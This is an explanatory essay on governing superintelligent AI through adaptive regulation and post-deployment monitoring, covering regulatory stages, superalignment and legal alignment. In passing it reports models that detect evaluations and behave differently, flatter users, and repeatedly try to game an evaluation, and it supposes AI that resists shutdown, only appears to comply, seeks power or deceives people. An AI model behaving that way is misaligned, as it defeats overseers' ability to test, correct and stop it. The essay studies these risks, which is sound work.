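# Whether adaptive regulation and post-deployment monitoring can govern superintelligent AI

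## Superintelligence and the points at which regulation can act

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. No publicly known system fits that description, but several large companies are trying to build one, and governments have begun writing rules for the most capable existing models. Two ideas recur in those efforts. Adaptive regulation means rules designed to be revised, either on a schedule or when evidence triggers it; the AI proposals that use the term mostly start with light rules. Post-deployment monitoring means watching a system's behaviour, use and effects after release, so that people can report and correct problems. Both ideas have long histories in drug safety and aviation. Lawyers, officials and AI researchers disagree about whether they could work on a system much more capable than the people in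 charge of it.

### What counts as superintelligence

AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it in nearly the same way, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Both definitions depend mainly on breadth. Chess programs have beaten every human player for decades, but they are far from superintelligent because they are useless at anything else.

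AI in late 2026 falls between the chess program and Bostrom's intellect. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that engineers at some of the leading AI companies say current models write a large majority of the code that goes into the next ones. Yet models in public use still make things up and flatter the people they talk to. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), lists both among the problems that surfaced after release. If progress stays this uneven, there will probably be no single day on which a regulator can say that superintelligence has arrived.

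Making such a system pursue what people intend is a separate technical problem, which researchers call superalignment. Regulation applies to the companies and people around the system, and regulators need points at which they can intervene.

### The life of a model

A model goes through roughly six stages, which overlap in practice: training, testing, internal deployment, release, use, and withdrawal or replacement. Along the way, evidence about the model accumulates and the number of people a mistake could hurt grows.

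During training, there is little to examine except the data and computing power going into the model, from which the developer can guess at the result. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A regulator could also demand advance notice of a large training run, protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a permit. All of these measures rely on prediction, because the finished model does not exist yet.

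Once a model exists, people can test it. A government can require the developer to run evaluations, let outsiders run them, or share the results before the model goes on sale. The EU has a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, developers who sign it must report to the EU's AI Office on the risks they found and what they did about them before the model reaches the market. Test results are much better evidence than a count of the arithmetic steps used in training, but they have known limitations. Rao and colleagues note that most tests take place in controlled settings and that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently outside tests.

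Internal deployment is the stage that outsiders see least. A developer can use a model for its own software and research, often before any customer uses it. This produces evidence from real work, including logs of what the model did and where it went wrong, but the company holds all of it. A regulator could require incident reports from inside the company or place outside assessors there. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers this stage in principle, because it commits signatories to managing risk from general-purpose AI (GPAI) throughout the lifecycle, including development before a model goes on the market. Rao and colleagues start the "post-deployment" period when a system enters at least partial working operation, and a model that writes code for its developer arguably meets that test. A law that applies only from public release would not cover this internal use.

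Release can be gradual. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, the report of a 2016 conference on adaptive rules, records Hans-Georg Eichler of the European Medicines Agency saying that a regulator can license a drug first for the patients with the greatest unmet need and widen access later. AI models could be released in the same way, starting with a few vetted users. The form of release matters at least as much as the audience. Many companies keep the model on their own servers or a cloud provider's and sell access, so the host can see the traffic. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model on private hardware, where usage data becomes hard to collect at scale, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) observe in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*.

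The richest evidence comes once a model is in use. Stein and colleagues sort it into three kinds: where companies have built the model into their products, what people do with those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. They want governments to combine all three, and give hiring as an example. If many employers screen CVs with the same few AI systems, the same applicants may lose out everywhere, and no single complaint would reveal the pattern. The most obvious requirement a regulator can impose at this stage is prompt reporting. According to BCLP, the EU deadlines are two days when a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for a government-run adverse event reporting system, modelled on the ones doctors use for drugs and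 vaccines, that would take reports from both developers and users.

The last point at which regulation can act is when a model is withdrawn or replaced. A government could order a company to withdraw a model, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can with a medicine. A company that hosts its own model can switch it off, but nobody can switch off copies that strangers have downloaded. Replacement is more common than withdrawal. After a replacement, a year of incident reports may be about the old model, while the new one may have abilities the old one lacked. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code addresses this by making developers assess risks before a significant update as well as before a first release.

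### Two tools that come apart

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) defines adaptive regulation more strictly than everyday use does. Its term, planned adaptation, covers a rule only if the government commits in advance to re-examining it from scratch and someone makes a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-examination. Rules that change after a scandal don't count. Of the 32 candidate American initiatives the paper considers, mostly in environment, health and safety, five met both conditions: the programmes for air quality, aircraft safety and drug safety, and two sets of nutrition standards.

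The rejected cases are just as useful, because they show agencies doing one half of the idea without the other. Some agencies changed or scrapped rules without really trying to find out what the rules had done, which McCray and colleagues call changing without learning. Others learned about the effects of their rules but didn't change them. The US highway safety agency, for example, produced a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but none of the staff the researchers interviewed knew of a rule that the agency had adjusted as a result.

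Under this definition, a rule need not start light. The US Environmental Protection Agency's reviews of its air standards have tightened some and relaxed others. The definition also leaves open how rules should be revised. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* lists scheduled reviews, sunset clauses (under which a rule lapses unless someone renews it) and adjustments triggered by a measured signal. "Agile" governance is a looser term with nearly the same meaning. *Why innovation needs smarter governance, not just faster tech*, written by Winickoff and King for the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), uses it for a style of policymaking that also includes supervised experiments and industry codes of conduct.

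Definitions of monitoring vary mainly in how far they reach. Rao and colleagues confine themselves to an AI system and the components it directly interacts with. Within that limit they still find six things to watch:

- whether the system works as intended
- whether its service stays up
- how it deals with the people using it
- whether it resists attack and misuse
- whether it complies with the law
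- whether its large-scale effects are good for people

Stein and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include economic indicators such as employment and income gaps. This broader sense is the useful one for governance, because a system can function perfectly and still do damage.

A government can adopt adaptive regulation or monitoring without the other, though people often discuss them together. A law could require every developer to report incidents for the next fifty years but contain no provision for changing anything in response, which would be monitoring under a fixed rule. The EU's training threshold is an adaptive rule that takes effect before there is anything to monitor. Article 51 provides for the Commission to amend the 10^25 figure as technology develops. Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, explains that better algorithms and more efficient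 hardware will change what a given amount of computation can produce. An adaptive rule does need evidence, but the evidence need not come from products in use. For air quality, much of it came from a ten-year research programme on fine particles.

### Two old problems, and the motor car

Regulators of new technology face the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than law. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes innovation speeding up while legislatures gridlock and regulations ossify, leaving some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. A passage from the same book, reprinted in *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, describes two basic responses, which are to slow the technology or to make the law better at adapting. Much of the argument over superintelligence is about which of these to choose.

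The car illustrates the gap between a technology's spread and its regulation. Americans had registered about 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900 and almost 500,000 by 1910. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, notes that the effort to clean up car pollution began after millions of dirty cars were on the road. In 1977, Congress amended the law to require the US government to review its air standards, including those for exhaust gases such as carbon monoxide, every five years.

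Some lawyers think the gap between law and new technology is exaggerated. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a well-designed legal system rarely needs new rules for new technology, because fraud is still fraud whatever tool the fraudster uses. It also argues that premature regulation can lock in early designs. The argument is fair for familiar harms committed with new tools, but weaker where the harm itself is new.

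David Collingridge described a second problem, besides slow lawmaking, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This is the Collingridge dilemma. His own example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 almost anything about the car's design could be changed, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol, so faster lawmaking alone would not have prevented smog in twentieth-century cities. Now everyone can see the damage, but changing course means changing all the other things that have grown up around the car.

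Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and it does little damage before they fix it. Adaptive regulation is essentially the same idea. Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and the right amount to spend depends on how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can know early on. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy's answer is that ignorance is never so complete. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for instance, were far easier to forecast than those of the first petrol cars.

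The historical record mostly supports this softer version. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks rather well since the 1970s, especially where the mechanism of harm was familiar, as with emissions from a new fuel-burning engine. They have done worse with technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined, a description that fits general-purpose AI well. The article adds that letting damage grow before bringing it under control counts as success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment.

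### Adequate for what?

The question of whether adaptive regulation and monitoring are "adequate" for superintelligence is too vague. The answer may differ between a chatbot on a company's servers, a model that outperforms every mathematician but little else, and a system that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. It may also differ for a model that its developer uses only internally.

Whether regulation can work after deployment also depends on the harm. Biased hiring software injures people, but an employer can stop using it and a court can award damages. The extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the risk factors in the EU code already include whether a risk could materialise faster than anyone can mitigate it and whether the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

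Adaptive regulation of superintelligent AI, meaning systems that far exceed the best humans in nearly every domain, has to be compared with the alternatives. These include existing law alone, compulsory tests that let a government block a release, and deliberately slowing or banning development. Each has its own drawbacks and ways of failing. The question is whether rules that officials revise as evidence comes in, much of it from monitoring after release, would limit harms, including irreversible ones, better than these alternatives would.

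## What "superalignment" means and how regulation differs from alignment research

OpenAI gave the word "superalignment" its best-known meaning on 5 July 2023, when it announced a research team of that name. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the problem as how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. The company aimed to solve the core technical challenges within four years. It put its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, in charge, and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. OpenAI said that managing the risks would also require "new institutions for governance", but treated this as separate from the team's work.

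The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a human one, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work on aligning more capable systems. Before trusting that first researcher, OpenAI would need a way to train it on tasks that people struggle to grade, and a way to search its behaviour and internals for problems. OpenAI would also test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that its methods caught them.

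OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after about ten months. *What is superalignment?*, an IBM explainer by Jonker and McGrath, attributes the decision to shifting priorities. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. One said that nobody had ever clearly defined the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a token amount for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that he still hopes to build a model that does alignment research as well as people do.

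### The supervision problem

OpenAI started the team because existing alignment methods depend on people judging what a model produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used for the models behind ChatGPT, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. If raters can't tell a sound argument from a persuasive bad one, they reward both, and the model learns to produce whatever they accept.

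*Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mediocre mathematician who has to supervise an AI that offers a novel proof of a famous conjecture. Mathematics is one of the easier cases, since a computer can check a proof line by line if someone writes it in a formal language. Nobody has a program that can do the same for a national pandemic plan or for the claim that next year's model is safe to release.

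Researchers can't experiment on a superintelligence, so they use a weak model in place of people and a stronger model in place of the superintelligence. OpenAI's team used a model at the level of GPT-2 to train one at the level of GPT-4. According to Jonker and McGrath, the stronger model then performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, better than the weaker model but well below its full capability.

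Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which copies of the company's model Claude worked on a problem of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's level and the strong student's full ability in seven days, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. When Anthropic tried the best method on one of its production models, though, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The copies had also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation.

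Automated alignment researchers are therefore no longer speculative, but this task was unusually easy to automate because a single number measured success. Most alignment problems have no such score. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that where reviewers must rely on judgement, optimisation leaves behind the mistakes they are least likely to catch. In September 2026, people at the leading companies still described aligning superintelligence as an open problem. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted in Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

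### How the meaning spread

Since 2023, others have used "superalignment" to mean different things. Kim and colleagues stay closest to OpenAI's problem and offer what they call its first formal definition. They begin with ordinary alignment, where U(A) is the average value of what an AI system does across all tasks and U(H) is the same for a human. The system counts as aligned if |U(A) − U(H)| is smaller than some small number ε. This definition doesn't work for superintelligence, because a superintelligent system that only matched people would be performing far below its ability.

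They therefore add a second quantity, capacity, written C, which covers the knowledge and skills a system has absorbed, whether or not it puts them to good use. Suppose C(A) is far above the capacity of even the most capable human. Superalignment then means adjusting the system, without changing C(A), so as to minimise

| D_U[U(A), U(H)] − D_C[C(A), C(H)] |

where D_U measures how far apart the AI and the human are in what they do, and D_C how far apart they are in capacity. Roughly, the system should outdo people in its conduct by as much as it outdoes them in its knowledge. Today's models already fall short of this in a small way, since they can recognise harmful content and still produce it.

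U combines competence, which is doing what the system is told, with conformity, which is doing what it ought to do. Kim and colleagues assume that there is one correct U and that it is good for everybody. That is reasonable in a definition, but it treats the contents of U as settled, when legislatures spend much of their time disagreeing about them.

*Redefining Superalignment* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a group of mostly Beijing institutions, moves further from OpenAI's version. Zeng and colleagues doubt that outside supervision can control a superintelligence, so they redefine superalignment as "co-alignment", in which people and machines adjust to each other over repeated interaction. People would keep the final decision, helped by automated checks they can understand. The machine would need something like self-awareness and empathy, so that it worked out for itself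 what was good for people. The safety limits would change as human values change, partly through the system's own reasoning.

This looks a little like adaptive regulation built into the AI itself. A regulator would immediately object that it is hard to hold a system to limits it helps to revise. Zeng and colleagues recognize a related danger, that an AI good at inferring what people think could use that skill to deceive them.

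Jonker and McGrath give superalignment its most political definition, "supervising, controlling and governing" artificial superintelligence systems. Governing involves courts, agencies and treaties, which OpenAI had kept separate from the research problem. The technical literature already mixes the two senses. Kim and colleagues quote nearly the same phrase to describe the problem OpenAI proposed, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't contain it.

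Confusing these two meanings can do real damage in a policy debate. A company might tell a parliamentary committee that superalignment will keep superintelligence safe, that its laboratory has solved superalignment, and that parliament therefore has no need to legislate. The first claim is plausible only if superalignment includes governance, but the second means only that the company's model does what the company intends. The conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody has yet decided what the company may have its model do. A minister could make the opposite mistake by opening a licensing office, calling it a superalignment programme, and assuming that somebody now knows how to make the systems obey. It is safer to use "superalignment" only for the technical problem, as OpenAI did, and a separate term for governance.

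### Two different jobs

| | Alignment research | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The AI system: its training, internals and behaviour | The companies and people who build, sell and run the system |
| Question | How can developers make the system do what they intend? | Who may build or run it, on what proof, and who answers for failure? |
| Tools | Training methods, tests, ways of reading a model's internals | Licences, reporting duties, inspections, fines, liability, bans |
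| Measure of success | The system does what people intend, even where they can't check | Harm stays within limits the public accepts, at a tolerable cost |
| Responsible party | Researchers, many of them inside AI companies | Legislatures, agencies and courts |

Alignment research and regulation need different evidence of success. In a footnote to its 2023 announcement, OpenAI counts evidence that convinces the machine learning and safety community as part of solving superalignment. Scientists work to that standard. A regulator needs evidence it can rely on even when the company supplying it has billions of dollars at stake in the result, and it may have to defend its decision in court.

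Even if alignment research succeeded completely, regulators would still have decisions to make. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) points out that a system that faithfully carries out its operator's intentions can still reinforce inequality or undermine democratic norms. Regulation can turn ethical guidelines against such harms into binding duties, such as mandatory impact assessments. OpenAI now accepts this division of responsibility, at least on paper. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* states that representative government, rather than private companies acting alone, should decide how society manages the risks of the most advanced AI.

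### Four cases

Suppose a company uses its superintelligent AI to run a growing share of its business. Whether the AI is aligned with the company's intentions is a separate question from whether the company is effectively regulated.

If the AI is aligned and the company that owns it is governed, a regulator can control the AI through the company. Suppose the AI has begun to fix prices in a way that no existing rule covers. The regulator writes a new rule, the company passes on the instruction and the AI stops. Adaptive regulation works best in this case, because revising the rule changes what the AI does.

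Without regulation, an AI aligned with its owner would also help that owner do harm. Transformer gives the example of an AI that is fully aligned with a ruthless scammer and runs a massive phishing attack for him. A superintelligence could do far more for such a person. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that if a few people controlled even human-level AI, their power would be unparalleled, and that plausibly nobody can be trusted with so much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to halt development, raises the same concern about whoever first aligns a superintelligence. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* adds permanent mass unemployment and the risk of AI-enabled coups to the problems that would remain after alignment was solved.

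The harmful owner is also a difficult case for post-deployment monitoring. The AI would pass every test of whether it follows instructions, and its owner would have no malfunction to report because the AI would be working as the owner intended. The harm would be detected only if someone outside the company monitored the AI's effects on other people.

Now suppose the company obeys the law but the AI doesn't obey the company. The regulator orders a shutdown, the company gives the command, and the AI resists or only appears to comply. *Misalignment or misuse?* draws on Bostrom and others for a general reason to expect resistance. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals would probably try to keep them. Regulation can still help by requiring tests before release, restricting what the AI can access, and forcing the company to report early warning signs while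 the AI is still weak enough to stop. But a fine has no effect on the AI, and revising a rule achieves nothing if the company can't make the AI follow it.

When the AI is misaligned and nobody governs the company, even these partial protections depend on goodwill. The company's engineers might notice the warning signs first, but no law would require them to tell anyone.

A company could go from governed to ungoverned without any change in its AI. If the AI is a loyal superintelligence, the company might become stronger than the agency that is supposed to regulate it, for instance by outspending the agency in every lawsuit or by getting the law changed.

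### What each side needs from the other

Regulators need technical research to do their job. A law can require proof that a model won't resist shutdown, but researchers have to invent a test that can prove it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a long list of this unfinished work, with priorities arranged by policy area. The list includes evaluating whole systems, verifying that they work as specified, building secure facilities where outsiders can run tests, and assessing the risk of loss of control, for which good measurements are still missing. Until such tests exist, a rule that requires models to pass them before release will either block releases or have little effect, depending on how strictly officials interpret it.

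Researchers in turn depend on conditions that regulation creates, especially time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay that an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, argues that safety work takes time at every stage, and that developers fail if they move to the next generation of AI before that work is finished. Automated research can shorten the wait, but it also has to be finished before developers move on.

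Incentives matter as well, as the missing 20% illustrates. OpenAI made a public promise about safety research in units that nobody had defined, and no outsider had the power to audit it. A regulator could at least have required a definition and an annual account. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests a more ambitious scheme. The government would specify in advance the point at which automated AI research becomes severely risky. If companies crossed that threshold, it would reward them for moving resources from the riskiest work to work that makes automation safer. The piece acknowledges that the benefits might not outweigh the downsides, partly because the government might carry out the scheme badly.

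### The case against superalignment research

Some people who want strong regulation do not want more alignment research. Stephen Casper, an MIT-trained computer scientist hired by Harvard's Kennedy School to teach public policy, told the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2026 that he supports a pause in AI development and would also like to halt research into aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals.

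Casper gives most of his reasons in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025). He writes that alignment with an operator's intentions is enough for safety only if the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible, and if the combined effects of many systems don't cause a catastrophe. He doubts both conditions. Powerful technologies tend to spread, so sooner or later some of the developers will be malicious or reckless. He compares AI with nuclear technology, where the "alignment" problem is practically solved because reactors reliably produce electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities. The danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons.

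Casper also thinks progress in alignment does harm, because it speeds up AI development and makes misuse more effective. He finds the focus on alignment suspiciously convenient for the companies, because it lets them present the AI as the thing to fear while proposing a solution that would make them enormously rich and powerful.

About half of Casper's own research is technical, and much of that concerns safeguards for openly published models that survive deliberate tampering, so his argument isn't against technical safety work in general. The disputed premise is that better alignment isn't necessary. In the discussion under his essay, he says people are more likely than not already good enough at it. Some others hold similar views. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment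 work. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research funding agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), partly agrees in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. The supervision problem explains why these views are compatible. People can still check much of what today's models do, so success in aligning them is weak evidence about systems whose work nobody can check.

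A commenter on Casper's essay argued by analogy that BSL-4, the strictest standard of biological containment, was worth inventing even though some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions. In the commenter's view, one group should develop the precautions and make them cheap, while others campaign for laboratories to use them or for the riskiest work to stop. Casper replied that he was glad such protocols exist and that he objected to the amount of attention alignment gets from the leading companies and their allies. That objection is much milder than his 2026 call for a halt.

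The milder claim is the better one. Casper's own prediction that the technology will spread counts against a halt. If reckless people are going to get very capable AI, a method of controlling it that they could copy cheaply would be useful. A successful pause would make the work less urgent, but governments would still need a way to judge when it was safe to end the pause. *Position* (2026) warns that censors can use alignment methods, but it rejects stopping the research because misalignment becomes more dangerous as AI systems act with less human oversight.

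Some of Casper's critics go too far in the other direction. Another commenter expects aligned superintelligence to make most of today's institutional problems obsolete, since greater intelligence helps people coordinate. Superintelligence might do this, but only if the people whose intentions it follows want to coordinate with everyone else, and the scammer with the obedient AI does not.

### Building systems to obey the law

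Another way to deal with the harmful owner is to change what the AI is aligned with. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), including Casper, propose designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. A legally aligned AI would refuse to make fraudulent claims about a product even if its owner asked for them, and even if the law of fraud didn't formally apply to software. Where the rules don't settle a question, it might use judges' methods for applying old law to new facts.

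Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, contrasts alignment with pre-emptive regulation by calling alignment "educational rather than carceral". Legal alignment uses the law as a source of what to teach AI systems, but the laws still bind companies and people. Kolt and colleagues say that legal alignment doesn't replace regulation, and they call it a lower bound. Plenty of harmful conduct is legal, and in some countries the law is itself used to do harm. Hints of legal alignment appear in California and New York statutes, which describe certain risks as conduct by an AI model that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

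Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI system could consult a regularly updated database of the law where it operates. If that worked, adaptive regulation could be faster, because a legislature could change the behaviour of systems already in use by amending a statute, without waiting for anyone to retrain them.

Instructing today's AI agents to comply with the law sometimes improves their compliance, and researchers can measure the improvement. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) explains why this may not carry over to superintelligence. A much more capable agent might avoid open violations but commit others that people can't readily detect. Other AI systems could check for these violations, but people would then have the same problem supervising those systems. Kolt also considers requiring companies to include legal compliance in the documents that shape their models' behaviour.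 When he wrote, Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude did not list legal compliance among the model's hard constraints.

Existing law may also be the wrong target, because lawmakers wrote it for humans. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would do, and most crimes require a guilty mind. Courts could adapt those ideas, or developers could build AI to avoid anything that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. Even perfect obedience to the law might not be enough, because billions of AI agents could rapidly make small decisions that are each lawful and harmless but destructive in total. Kolt notes that the law has faced a similar problem for centuries with corporations and governments, which have more than human powers, and describes its record with them as mixed.

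His last difficulty is the most awkward for advocates of rules that change often. AI systems can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like a judge's. As they take on more of this work, they will help to write the rules meant to constrain them, perhaps faster than people can learn them. Corporations have long influenced the laws that govern them, sometimes for antisocial ends. If officials reopen a rule every year, AI systems will have many more chances to shape their own limits than if the rule stands for decades.

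## The case for regulating step by step as evidence arrives

A rule that stands for decades keeps its original mistakes, and supporters of adaptive regulation think that early rules for a new technology usually contain big ones. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (February 2026), the policy scholars Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried mainly that passengers would die from lack of oxygen at speeds above 20 miles an hour, and neglected boiler explosions.

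### Early rules and why they last

American lawmakers have made similar mistakes more recently. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, but as Winter and Bullock point out, the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. California nearly made the same kind of mistake with SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1, its leading reasoning system. If SB 1047 had become law, changing the $100 million threshold would have required a new bill.

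Reuel and Undheim (2024) made an earlier case for this position in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, with the EU's AI Act as their cautionary example. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The draft sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were, and general-purpose models, which have no single use, didn't fit. Lawmakers could add provisions for them only because negotiations were still under way. The Commission can revise the Act's training threshold, although Reuel and Undheim say nobody can. Winter and Bullock give a better example of something the Act fixed too early, which is its choice to regulate models rather than the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with its own obligations.

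Bad rules would matter less if governments repealed them promptly. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser observe that agreement on a regulation is often so hard to reach that few people want to reopen it, even when new evidence suggests they should. In 2023 the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* (2025) calls the usual approach "regulate-and-forget" and finds that member governments still lag in evaluating rules after adopting them. Dean Ball, a prominent sceptic of AI regulation who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking in a "suboptimal dynamic" and so bringing about the world he wanted to avoid.

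Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser write that waiting to regulate is also a decision, a bit like letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up. They think the choice between acting too early and acting too late is a false one, because it assumes that governments get only one attempt. People can usually change regulations when they understand the problem better, but for superintelligence this holds only if the first mistake leaves them able to make a second attempt.

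### What adaptive regulation asks of governments

The OECD wants governments to replace "regulate-and-forget" with "adapt-and-learn". This means scanning for new technologies before they spread, consulting people early, trying rules out under supervision, and reviewing them afterwards. Most of this is ordinary good administration, but governments have been slow to adopt these practices. Only about a third of OECD members say their procedures for assessing a proposed rule address the challenges innovation creates.

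The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021) had already set out the principle. Ministers gave unlikely events with very large effects as one reason for more agile regulation, so the principle covered more than small, frequent harms. They also acknowledged that flexible rules may leave officials with more discretion and more case-by-case trade-offs, and they proposed to address this through public involvement and close monitoring of results.

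Reuel and Undheim make a more specific proposal, based on adaptive governance in environmental management, where officials have to look after ecosystems that nobody fully understands. A government would set minimum standards based on what it knows now and revise them at fixed intervals. Unlike voluntary codes, these standards would be as binding as any others. Committees inside government, with permanent officials and invited outside experts, would recommend changes, and the original law could provide a faster process for adopting them.

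Their paper ends with a list of what could go wrong: limited oversight, shallow analysis, uncertainty for businesses, and regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulator. They also consider AI systems capturing the regulator, though in 2024 they called this highly speculative. Their fixes include scheduled periods for deeper analysis and public consultation. These would help, but they would also sacrifice some of the speed that made the approach attractive.

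In *Agile AI governance*, published by the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga make this case more confidently. They argue that the most serious operational risks emerge after release, as systems adapt or interact with other systems. They therefore want continuous monitoring instead of periodic audits, and safeguards that adjust when measured effects cross a preset threshold, as in disease surveillance. Banifatemi is the chief responsible AI officer at Cognizant, an IT company, and the article presents a Cognizant product as an example to follow. It also claims that organisations which monitor systematically suffer fewer delays, but gives no figures. The point about timing is plausible for a customer-service agent that drifts over several months, but much less obviously true of a model that could do serious damage on its first day of use inside the laboratory.

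### Radical optionality

Winter, who directs the Institute for Law & AI, and Bullock, a senior research fellow there, give the most developed argument for learning first. Under their strategy of "radical optionality", governments would avoid heavy regulation for now while building up their ability to regulate well later. It rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
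- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
- A technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

Regulators should hold off on detailed rules while so much is uncertain, but they should start preparing now because the lead time is long. Winter and Bullock add that institutions are bad at responding to exponential growth. The International Energy Agency spent over a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25% a year, a rate that makes an industry more than nine times as large in ten years. An agency that waits until such growth is obvious before it starts hiring will staff itself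 for a problem several times smaller than the one it ends up with.

Winter and Bullock don't try to prove that transformative AI is possible. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) extends the period to about 15 years and asks readers to accept only a small chance that it will arrive. The definition of transformative AI also covers more than superintelligence, since an AI could transform the economy while still being worse than people at many things. This makes the case for preparing easier to accept, but it also means that Winter and Bullock designed the strategy for a wide range of futures, of which superintelligence is one of the most extreme.

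Winter and Bullock take the case for laissez-faire seriously. Heavy regulation of nuclear power arguably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned dirtier fuels instead. Yet hardly anybody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to the military as those weapons are, some regulation will follow, and an unprepared government will probably regulate badly and harshly. Winter and Bullock suspect that techno-optimists who oppose all regulation tacitly assume AI won't become very powerful.

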